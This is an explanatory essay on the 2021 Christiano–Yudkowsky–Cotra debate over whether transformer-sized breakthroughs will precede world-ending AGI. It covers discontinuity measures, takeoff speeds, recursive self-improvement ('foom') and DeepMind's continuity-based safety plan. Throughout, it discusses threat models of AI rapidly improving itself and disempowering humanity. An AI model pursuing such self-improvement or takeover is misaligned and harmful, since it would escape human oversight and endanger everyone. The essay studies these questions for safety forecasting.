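# Will There Be More Jumps Like GPT Before World-Ending AGI?

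## What the question asks and where it comes from

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra argued for several days in an online chat room about how AI would progress from the systems of that year to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. They were particularly concerned with the path to a world-ending AGI, meaning one powerful enough to kill or permanently disempower humanity, however likely it is to do so. All three worked on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California; Christiano had recently left the company OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center; and Cotra forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The transcript appeared on the forum LessWrong on 25 November, according to GreaterWrong (2021),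 an alternative interface to the forum.

Much of the argument concerned a recent example, the transformer. This design for neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers tuned on data) came out in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Christiano told Yudkowsky not to expect more wins as big as the transformer, and Yudkowsky answered that he did expect them.

On 24 September Christiano also predicted how the dispute would go wrong. He expected no sudden jump in any measure people were already tracking. Instead, Yudkowsky would point to a new application nobody had considered. Christiano would answer that it wasn't very valuable, while Yudkowsky would think it looked more like a world-ending AGI appearing without warning. Christiano's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He would say that it was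 close to the deep learning trend, extended backwards. Yudkowsky would object that nobody had measured that trend beforehand. Christiano would reply that nobody had bothered because the method had lagged behind older Go programs until about two years earlier, and the prize was too small to attract a large effort.

### The transformer and the GPT models

A language model predicts how a passage continues by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training compares those probabilities with the token that comes next in the text, then adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly so that it gives that token a higher probability next time.

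Before 2017, neural networks for text were usually recurrent, and the best-known kind was the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a passage one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. Details from much earlier in the passage tend to fade from the summary. Each step also needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up training on a given passage.

The transformer, which a group mostly at Google designed for machine translation, drops the running summary and uses a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network scores how relevant the other words in view are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from those words in proportion to their weights. In "the keys that the porter lost were rusty", it can learn to put a large weight on "keys" when it processes "were", however many words separate them. Because processing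 a word doesn't require a summary from the word next to it, the hardware can work on a whole passage at once during training. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and Christiano described the history as a lot like taking the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention, though the gain in the original translation results was large enough to surprise him.

GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer". GPT-1, released in 2018, had about 117 million parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the text of several thousand books, then trained it further for each task, such as answering questions. This showed that one general round of text prediction helped with many tasks. GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters and training text from millions of web pages. It wrote coherent paragraphs and could attempt summaries and translations without further training, though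 usually poorly. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. A user could now type a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. It could also add and subtract small numbers, which smaller models mostly failed to do.

The design barely changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a session of 21 September, whose transcript Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published separately, Christiano mentioned small changes to normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. He said spending had increased a hundredfold. This is an example of scaling, which means improving a model by adding compute, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter per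 token of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

Compute also provides a way to compare new ideas with extra spending. An idea that lets a model reach the old performance with a quarter of the compute is worth as much as a fourfold increase in the training budget. Christiano used the same figure in the debate, saying he would be surprised by a clever innovation that did more good than spending four times as much on compute.

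### Measuring a jump in years

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a more general way to measure jumps. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looks to past technologies for clues about AI. A discontinuity happens when a single advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate.

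How far ahead of trend a jump is depends on which trend we assume. In an invented example, the best translation program can coherently translate a text of 100 words in 2001, 200 words in 2002 and 400 in 2003. Then in 2004 somebody releases a program that handles 3,200. If the trend was a yearly doubling, we would have expected 800 words in 2004 and 3,200 in 2006, so the new program is two years early. If the trend was a straight line, rising by the average gain of 150 words a year, we would have expected 550 words in 2004, and the same program is nearly eighteen years early.

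AI Impacts leaves the choice of line to judgment. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group generally fits a straight line or an exponential and takes an average rate from the earlier data. By this method, it finds a jump in computer chess in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. It rarely finds jumps of more than a century. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts ten robust ones.

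Christiano did the same kind of calculation on 21 September for DeepMind's self-taught Go program. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, the program was about 3,200 points above the leading system of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware the program used while playing, and some more because games a program plays against itself exaggerate rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. A note he added later settles on ten. His first estimate, made on the morning of 21 September, was only about five. One careful person's estimate for one board game doubled, which is a reason to be wary of reading much into the difference between a five-year jump and a ten-year one.

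Yudkowsky had a different complaint, about the choice of unit. Christiano's first pass measured progress in "stones", the handicap unit of Go, and Yudkowsky suspected that somebody might have looked back for a unit that made the result seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before DeepMind's programs, and that his stones stood for fixed Elo differences anyway. That answers the objection in this case, but it is a fair objection to any trend that an analyst first draws after the event.

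The yardstick fails when a measure starts from zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world goes from zero to one, which is formally infinitely many years of progress. Every new product does this, so the group treats such firsts separately. Much of what struck people about GPT-3 was a first in this sense, something no program had usefully done before. This is one reason the two sides disagreed about whether anything had jumped.

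### What "the GPT jump" can mean

Somebody who says that GPT was a jump may mean that a measured trend broke, that the result surprised forecasters, or that a single new idea produced the advance. These claims often appear together, but each can be true without the others.

GPT-3 surprised many people, though it contained almost no new ideas. In the 14 September session that Yudkowsky and Christiano published, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, added very little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go. New ideas can also arrive without a jump. Yudkowsky's candidate for the biggest insight in modern AI was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers without the training signal exploding or vanishing. He said this insight took years and a series of smaller inventions to produce results, and that most of those inventions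 brought no great leap in ability when first introduced.

Surprise is the least dependable of the three as evidence about the technology, because it depends heavily on who was forecasting and what they had just seen. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol and that he had not disagreed with them. Events with a 20% chance happen often. He also remembered AlphaGo Zero as less of a shock than AlphaGo, since by then there was a precedent, though he allowed that it may have been the greater accomplishment. Surprise still matters to anyone who wants warning of a dangerous AI, because a trend that looks smooth ten years later does not help people who did not know at the time which trend to watch.

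### Jumps before AGI, and AGI as a jump

People also confuse the question of whether large jumps will come before AGI with the question of whether AGI will itself be a jump. Christiano, for example, counted the transformer as a big win, along with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. But he still expected AGI to come gradually, because he thought innovations start small and grow into something more like an industry before they matter much.

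He had a test for gradual, too. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicted a complete four-year period in which it doubles before the first one-year period in which it does, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody fell over dead. On his picture the last step is enormous and the economic graphs may show nothing odd beforehand, so a calm decade would not count for much against him. Nor would one more transformer, on its own, refute Christiano about AGI, although he did concede that the gains in the original transformer paper were evidence against his view. He was not certain of it in any case: Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.)

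Cotra asked whether an AI could improve itself with no human help until it was vastly superhuman, which the three called "foom", in two hours, or whether this would take two years. Christiano thought the first foom could not take two hours, since an AI that could do it in two years would surely come earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it must come more than two years before the faster one, as it would need to in order to finish first. They disagreed about how the time required for foom would fall, and nobody had any data on this. Christiano's rough guess was that it halves every year. At that rate, it would take about thirteen years to fall from two years to two hours, so a two-year foom would finish long before a two-hour one became possible. If the time instead drops from never to a few hours at some threshold, as Christiano took Yudkowsky to believe,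 the possibility of a slower foom would not rule out a fast one happening first.

### Smooth progress can be fast

"Gradual" in this debate means without a break from the trend, so gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It reaches about 73 after six years and about 219 a year later. Each year's gain accounts for two thirds of the new total. A rise from 5 to 15 in one year produces a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. By the AI Impacts yardstick, neither rise is a discontinuity, because the trend predicts that the AI's IQ will triple each year.

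Christiano's sketch of a takeoff is steeper. While humans do the research, each doubling of AI output takes a year. Once AI does the research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three. If the pattern held, the remaining doublings would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, so output would grow without limit within a year. Physical limits would stop it at some point. AI Impacts likewise argues that each step of self-improving AI would be only a little faster than the last, so the growth would not strictly be a discontinuity, but it might look very much like one to humans.

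This is also why Christiano could say that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, with weaker systems changing the world in the years before it. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He was counting forward from 2021, and said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts later than he did. Both statements can be true because the two men were measuring from different dates.

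A jump can be quite small. In 2007, computer chess gained five years of progress in one jump, but this came a decade after a machine had beaten the world champion and changed very little outside computer chess.

Yudkowsky readily granted that some step in any process is continuous if one looks closely enough. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile that physicists built at the University of Chicago. He wrote that there was an almost critical pile one hour before there was a critical one. Christiano claimed that the corresponding gap for AI would more likely be years.

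## The view that more jumps as large as the transformer will come

On 22 September 2021, while arguing about what to bet on, Yudkowsky summarized his view of technological trends. He said that trends in a particular technique often break down, and that trends in a metric people can game often continue but stop reflecting what people wanted the metric to measure. He said that trends spanning several techniques occasionally rise above their earlier course, when somebody invents a new algorithm on the level of the transformer.

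The first part reflects his view that a method improves as people add compute, then saturates, after which more training does little until somebody finds a new method. He guessed that the best text networks from the years before the transformer would have failed outright or levelled off if researchers had scaled them up to the size of GPT-1. Christiano thought that almost anything developed at one scale works badly at a much larger one, compared with a method that people keep adjusting as it grows.

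If techniques do saturate, how much a new idea seems to help depends on when you measure it. At first it may look only slightly better than the old method, which still works well at the sizes people can afford. Yudkowsky thought a big win might start this way and, after a couple of years and several supporting inventions, improve results as much as four or ten times the compute would.

His example for the second part was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the same week, the two discussed how such graphs fail. Yudkowsky recalled that home computers got much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, yet people kept the line straight by changing what was on the axes. He saw the same danger in parameter counts. A "mixture of experts" model runs only part of its network for each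 token, so a company can announce trillions of parameters without using as much computation as the number suggests.

Yudkowsky applied this to GPT-4, which did not yet exist. He would not have been very surprised if GPT-4 had followed the benchmark trends but still seemed barely smarter than GPT-3 in conversation, though he thought this was more likely to happen somewhere on the way to GPT-6. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinions Cotra said were behind most of Open Philanthropy's, expected benchmarks and apparent intelligence to keep rising together, because people's ratings of how much sense a model made had so far tracked the benchmarks well. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. They had held over eight or nine factors of ten, which made Shulman confident about the next couple, but not about ten more. He too expected the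 curves to bend eventually, but later than Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky believed that many more inventions like the transformer are possible, or like batch normalisation, a rescaling step that makes deep networks easier to train. He was less sure that anyone would find them soon, because employers might not be paying people to search for them when the same people could do work with a predictable payoff. His view is therefore consistent with more jumps but does not imply that one will come by any particular date.

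Cotra pointed out that if past progress in AI software came partly from inventions like the transformer, then anyone who extends the trend already assumes more of them. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that more will come without contradicting a smooth forecast. To disagree with that forecast, he would have to expect considerably bigger advances than the transformer, and Cotra suspected that he did.

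### How many insights remain

On 24 September he said he expected AGI to take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four. He did not expect it to come from "Stack More Layers", his phrase for making the same networks bigger, or from many shallow insights.

In April 2023 he gave a lower estimate in a six-minute TED talk. He said that the companies scaling AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity, and that nobody knew how to calculate when. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records his "wild guess" that it would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". The conference ran from 17 to 21 April in Vancouver. The magazine Cool Hunting shows him among the speakers, and Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) confirms the week. The podcast version, Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*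 (2023), came out on 11 July, about three months after he gave the estimate.

The talk gives no reason for the number, and the two estimates use different units. When Christiano asked in 2021 whether the transformer was a big insight, Yudkowsky said it was hard to know how history would judge it. He was confident that the discovery of how to train deep networks counted, and he knew of nothing of similar size since. A "big insight" in 2021 may therefore have been larger than a transformer, in which case his estimate fell by more than the difference between the numbers. The target also changed from AGI to something smarter than humanity, which should require more ideas if anything. The two ranges still overlap at one and two, but the 2023 range added zero, the possibility that existing methods would be enough.

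The most likely cause of the lower estimate is the progress of the GPT models in between. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before the talk. Yudkowsky had granted in 2021 that Christiano's view, and Dario Amodei's, had predicted GPT-3's success more narrowly than his own. (Amodei had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.) He had added that a disappointing GPT-4 would be stronger evidence against their view than GPT-3 had been for it. If he thought GPT-4 had done well, he would naturally have lowered his estimate.

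### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky often compared AGI to the Wright Flyer, the aeroplane that made the first powered flights in 1903. The Wright brothers had built prototypes, but none was a machine that flew 80% slower, because earlier machines did not fly. Yudkowsky doubted that people at the time could have got far in predicting the Flyer from a grand story about transport, though it is easy to fit into one in hindsight. He expected that AGI would also have causes but would not be the climax of a trend.

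Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued a week earlier over one premise of this comparison, that a design with most of the right ingredients can produce very little of the result. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs need not have 95% of the ability. Yudkowsky asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas, and carried a tenth of the transactions. Similarly, a neural network may not work at all until its builders learn about batch normalisation. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it doesn't happen to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already made the easy improvements.

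Yudkowsky also argued that many inventions come from areas that receive little investment. He contrasted the Wright Flyer with total spending on transportation, and the first atomic pile with total spending on military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system. He concluded that a trillion dollars of AI research would not rule out a dangerous prototype in an area that received little of the money. He said Christiano's view requires the path to AGI to contain no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for knowable things that few people know.

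Christiano didn't accept AlphaGo as an example. In the transcript of 20 September, which he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of the jump. He attributed the gain to a large laboratory entering a field where an individual programmer had previously set the standard, an opportunity that wouldn't exist in a field with trillions of dollars behind it.

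Cotra replied that the first flight did not immediately change travel. The Kitty Hawk flight broke the trend in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to raise, but it did not suddenly change the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were working to lower. Aircraft took years and a lot of investment to matter to the travel industry. She said that on Christiano's view, the kind of AI that could transform the world had already had its Kitty Hawk moment, which hadn't been a huge deal at first either.

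This is a strong reply. The Flyer shows that the first of a kind can arrive without an earlier trend pointing to it, but it was a feeble aeroplane, and Yudkowsky's argument requires a first that is powerful almost at once. He argued separately that much of the delay between an invention and its effects comes from customers and regulators, and that a world-ending AI would not need either. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car for sale. This argument addresses the delay in adoption, but not the years of engineering between a machine that could barely fly and one that could carry passengers across an ocean. For those, Yudkowsky relied on the possibility that an AI which has just become general can improve very quickly when its owners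 add more chips.

### The sudden rise of humans

His most frequent example was our own species. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but nothing like 10% of our impact. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved able to design nuclear plants. Selection works by adding genes, and it did not add very many between the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and us. He argued that some modest change to a chimp-like mind must therefore open up a huge range of abilities together, and that if evolution could find such a change by chance, AI researchers might find one too.

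In *Takeoff Speeds*, the essay that started the exchange, Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimps for usefulness. A trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of other changes. Engineers, however, will be trying to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different for this reason. He also conceded that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works differently from evolution, since it can absorb enormous numbers of shallow patterns from data. But neither point implies that the curve will be smooth, and Yudkowsky accused Christiano of treating smoothness as the default whenever the evidence ran out.

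Shulman questioned whether the human case involved a new idea. He cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that brain mass in rodents grows as roughly the 1.6th power of the number of neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times the neurons would be about 40 times as heavy (10^1.6 ≈ 40). In primates the power is about 1.1, so a brain with ten times the neurons would be only about 13 times as heavy. Primates can therefore fit in far more neurons as their brains grow, and the shorter distances let signals cross the brain faster, which looks like an improvement in hardware rather than a new idea.

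Elephants are only an apparent counterexample. They have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of those are in the cerebellum, where they appear to help control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant cortex, in half the mass.

Shulman put the correlation between brain size and measured cognitive ability among living people at about 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves most of the variation to other causes. He suggested that some of these causes, such as the length of childhood or how rewarding an animal finds abstract thought, resemble the settings of a training run. He leaned towards this account but said the evidence did not cleanly establish it. The evidence weakens the case for a software breakthrough but does not rule one out.

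By then Yudkowsky had moved the key invention further back, to something that arose between the dinosaurs and the primates or birds and let their brains scale better. Cotra asked why its counterpart in AI should still lie in the future, when it might have been the neural network itself or backpropagation, the 1980s method for working out how to adjust each parameter. Yudkowsky thought the important piece was still missing because, although GPT-3 handled a wide range of text, he judged its generality shallower than a chimp's.

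Cotra also thought that if brain size explains much of the gap between chimps and humans, he should be more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. He replied that the Wright Flyer didn't have to contain a new kind of steel to be a surprise. That is a fair defence of sudden arrival, but it weakens the case for further breakthroughs. If more neurons turned something like a chimp into a human, the lesson for AI is that scaling can have abrupt effects even without another breakthrough like the transformer.

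### Bridges, ships and an unknown algorithm

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to using other technologies as evidence. He considered the possibility that an algorithm within reach, different from current methods, can reason about science as well as a human without enormous amounts of compute. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and Bensinger saw no reason why bridges should lengthen or ships grow more smoothly in a universe without it than in a universe with it.

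Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He imagined someone at the dawn of the hominids measuring how high various species fly, in order to calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere.

Bensinger himself suggested a possible link. Some worlds may be easier to understand and exploit than others, and in those worlds huge breakthroughs would turn up everywhere, in bridges as well as in AI. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, weakly endorsed this and added that competition among innovators is also common to both. Shulman, who replied most fully, argued that the ideas explored so far, including those in computer science, are spread out enough that the work of thousands of contributors mostly averages into steady progress. He thought feedback from AI to AI research could still make growth explosive at the end. But a giant leap from a single algorithm, with no cruder predecessors,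 at exactly that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", and he thought it should be given a correspondingly low probability.

Bensinger is right that surveys of past technologies are almost no evidence about whether the algorithm exists, though they are better evidence about how people find things. Cotra described the surveys as measuring how often people who put a lot of resources into improving something find an idea that improves it a great deal. Even if an algorithm is within reach, people might first find a weak version, which many groups then improve over several years. Bensinger answered that how weak a first version is depends mostly on the physics of the particular technology, so a base rate from unrelated technologies should count for little once we know which technology we are discussing. How much it should count depends partly on the base rate itself, and AI Impacts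 has collected the data.

### What the view predicts beforehand

Christiano was mainly frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying events surprised people like Christiano, while predicting little himself. He wrote that Yudkowsky's model "just seems crazy" because it has crazy things happening at the end and none before. He argued that if somebody can come out of nowhere with an AI that ends the world, somebody should also come out of nowhere with a product worth $100 billion a year.

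They tried to find a disagreement about Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Christiano expected its value to rise quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He half-offered to bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's forecast. This illustrates the complaint, because a forecaster who spreads his expectations that widely will rarely be badly wrong but earns little credit when a jump comes.

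Yudkowsky replied that regulation would hold down the earnings of even very capable AI, so he did not expect the sudden fortunes that Christiano thought his view implied. He also argued that benchmarks tend to stay on trend because people train towards them. He expected people's sense of how intelligent a system is to move differently, but that is hard to turn into a bet. He believed that he and Christiano each saw their own view as the ordinary one. If asked for a number, he thought, they would both consult the existing trend and give similar answers, and each would claim that the other's theory should have led to a different one.

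He did name some signs that would favour Christiano. Spending more than $50 billion on a single model would look a little like the world Christiano expected, and spending $10 trillion would look very much like it. Signs in his own favour were harder to find. After GPT-2 came out, he had thought a jump to universal translators that finally worked was plausible, but it had not happened by September 2021.

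Shulman proposed a clearer test. He would think Yudkowsky's view was right if error rates on automated programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, suddenly dropped because of one local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer's. Yudkowsky agreed that such drops were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. But he expected them to become more likely as AGI approached, and he would not predict them for the next three years. He also doubted that a discovery would have to be much bigger than the transformer to cause one.

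He and Christiano did eventually find one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

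## The view that jumps shrink as the field grows

Christiano based his forecast on how much work people have already put into a problem. When few people have worked on it, easy gains remain, and a group that is large compared with everyone before it can make a giant improvement. Once the problem looks valuable, more people work on it with more money, and they use up the easy gains. The next idea then has to improve on the work of thousands of people, and the team that finds it is a small part of the field. Christiano allowed that a small team might still get lucky, or be much smarter than everyone else, but he thought this became less likely as the field grew.

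He saw deep learning as an example. AlexNet and the transformer both came from groups that were small relative to the field, but he considered the transformer a much smaller win than AlexNet and expected later wins to keep getting smaller.

The claim applies to each field separately, so it allows big wins in new fields. Christiano thought AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was probably a bigger win than the transformer. He counted it as only slight evidence against his view, because he didn't know how many people had worked on the programs it beat. He predicted that DeepMind's team was large compared with the others. Yudkowsky guessed that it had about 20 deep learning researchers, while earlier efforts had one to three. That fits Christiano's account, but Yudkowsky thought the earlier researchers could have spent a thousand times more on compute without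 getting near DeepMind's results, because they would not have thought of its approach.

### The factor of four

Christiano expected smaller jumps to surprise him over time. He said that in a few years, even a clever innovation worth four times the compute would be very surprising. He defined an innovation as an idea that took little work to find relative to the total work on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a hundred startups had $10 billion between them and one spent $100 million and found something ten times more efficient. Christiano said it would, even though the startups had collectively spent a great deal on the search.

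He also guessed that a bright idea in machine translation already gave less than a tenfold advantage over contemporary rivals, though he admitted knowing very little about the field. For tasks that could transform the world, he expected the advantage to be less than twofold by the time AI could do them. If DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation results the following year with a tenth of the compute, he would take it as significant evidence against his view.

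*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given language-model performance every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together these amount to growth of roughly 11 times a year. At that rate, an idea that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four puts the field about seven months ahead, and an idea would have to cut it by a factor of more than 180,000 to put the field five years ahead. A jump measured in years is therefore much harder to achieve in a field that already moves this fast, even if new ideas are as powerful as earlier ones.

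Christiano thought rising costs would also smooth progress. Using 100 times more compute for a new result is easy when it costs $1 million, harder when it costs $100 million, and at $10 billion will happen only for the most important tasks. He expected most of the affordable scaling to have happened by the time AGI was near, so a new method would have little extra compute to use.

He did describe a case in which he agreed a new method would produce an abrupt takeoff. In that case, existing methods stop improving at 10²⁵ operations while researchers are working with 10³⁰, and somebody finds a method that uses the extra computation and gives more than a tenfold speedup. He said the transformer was not an example, because older methods had not stopped improving that far below the amount of computation people were using.

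Even so, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at roughly 30%, and gave the more extreme world Yudkowsky described a 10 to 20% chance. He gave similar odds to other strange futures, including one with no singularity at all. The crowded-field argument also holds only if the field has time to fill up. If AGI came within ten years, Christiano expected a much faster takeoff than he otherwise would, perhaps a year long, though very likely more than two months.

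### A leap at the moment AI research speeds up

Shulman argues that feedback from AI to AI research could make growth explosive without any single great idea. Someone who also expects a huge algorithmic leap at the same time is adding a second unlikely event, a "separate, additional miracle", and has to multiply the probabilities. If leaps of that size came, say, once every fifty years, the chance of one in a given two-year period would be about 4%.

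One reply is that the leap might start the feedback, in which case the timing would not be a coincidence. Shulman partly allowed for this, saying that a milestone is disproportionately likely to fall where progress is unusually easy, as when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics chips and AlexNet followed. But he still thought most milestones would not fall at such a point, and that an algorithmic change without precedent in computer science was an unlikely cause.

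The chance that a leap carries the field to AGI depends on the share of all progress that comes in leaps. Suppose leaps take up 2% of the time but deliver 20% of the improvement. If the threshold for AGI lies at a random point on the scale of improvement, the chance that a leap carries the field across it is 20%, ten times the 2% expected from time alone. Christiano similarly said the relevant question for the endgame was how much progress comes from unpredictable innovations or relatively small groups, and how much from scaling and ordinary work in small pieces.

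Yudkowsky would reject the random height, since he thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. Shulman doubted this because AI systems had learned so much mathematics and language while using far less computing power than he attributed to a human brain. They had also passed human ability in one domain after another over several decades, which he took as significant evidence that AI would arrive more smoothly than modern humans did.

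### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind have based a safety plan on a similar view. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over time. If AI systems took over machine learning research, abilities might jump within a short period, but research effort would have jumped too, so the assumption would still hold. The plan would then need AI to do much of the safety work as well, so that preparation could keep up.

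The assumption allows the company to test its methods on current models and find its mistaken beliefs as abilities grow. It can prepare for the abilities that the next several steps of scaling might bring and leave more powerful ones until later. For example, if it expects models to get better at hacking, it can improve its detection of misuse beforehand. Less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and Shah and colleagues accept that if progress were unpredictable enough, protecting against every possible increase would be impractical.

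The plan can tolerate some jumps, but a model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step, because the dangers of most concern involve complex plans that need reliable performance. Surprises must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and confined to narrow abilities, so that a model's weaknesses elsewhere usually limit what it can do.

They first cite the base rate from AI Impacts, which found few very large jumps in past technologies. They argue that jumps should be rare because when thousands of people work on a valuable problem, they split it into smaller ones. Some of these depend on one another, so solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Others are alternative routes to the same improvement, and their gains add up. If a hundred independent lines of work contribute equally on average, and the yearly gain from each typically varies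 by half its average, the total typically varies by only about a twentieth of its average.

This averaging works only if no single line of research can produce far larger gains than the rest. If one of the hundred occasionally yields a thousand times its usual gain, the total in such a year is about eleven times the normal one. So the argument depends on how large the gains from the best ideas can be, which the number of researchers doesn't determine.

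Shah and colleagues also cite evidence from AI, including two forecasting studies. Owen forecast a model's average score on broad collections of tasks from models trained with a tenth as much compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point from models trained with a twentieth as much compute. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step of scaling. In the two cases they describe, that step increased training compute about tenfold or more.

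These results are good evidence that scaling a known method gives fairly predictable average scores, but weaker evidence about a new method, which would probably follow its own curve, as the transformer did. Shah and colleagues think a new training technique within the current paradigm is unlikely to be a discontinuous improvement on existing ones, but they don't rule it out. They accept that their base rate may not apply to a big enough change of paradigm, and say they would have to rethink their whole plan if one came.

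The argument for future jumps that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that a model's reasoning might cross a threshold of coherence that unlocks many abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is a small-scale example, because it begins to help only once models are large enough. Shah and colleagues reply that this threshold is the size at which chain-of-thought prompting overtakes ordinary prompting, and that its average performance across tasks improves smoothly with model size. They expect crossing a threshold to have little effect, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely progress in jumps.

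The reply about chain of thought is reasonable for that case. But the general reply only repeats the base rate, which anyone who believes in an AI threshold already discounts. A threshold in reasoning could also affect many abilities at once, and the plan doesn't tolerate jumps of that kind.

Another danger, outside the usual inputs, is that somebody might find a way to get much more capability out of a model already on sale, using only ordinary customer access. Millions of users could then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety, without any new training run. Shah and colleagues call this potentially destabilizing.

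### The nanoGPT speedrun

Results from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, show in detail how small improvements add up. Contestants race to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, until its prediction error on a fixed body of text falls to 3.28. They all use the same hardware, eight graphics processors. The starting program, written by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took 45 minutes. By early 2025, contestants had cut the time to three minutes.

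In a LessWrong discussion that year, one participant argued that technology advances by discrete leaps, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually altering carriages. Another replied by citing the speedrun, whose contestants had made training 15 times faster through 21 separate innovations that changed almost every part of the model. He argued that progress can be smooth as long as there are many possible improvements and each is small once people have used up the easy ones.

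METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. By then the record time had fallen 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI research system had cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, which would make the total reduction about 35-fold.

On average, each of the first 21 NanoGPT speedrun records made training about 14% faster. The next 56 cut training time from about 3 minutes to 1.43, or roughly 1.3% per record. Christiano would expect gains to shrink like this, although the pace was uneven. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

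Small gains now take a lot of searching. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by AI coding agents on a related contest, where contestants may change little except the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. After about 10,000 training runs, the agents reached 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

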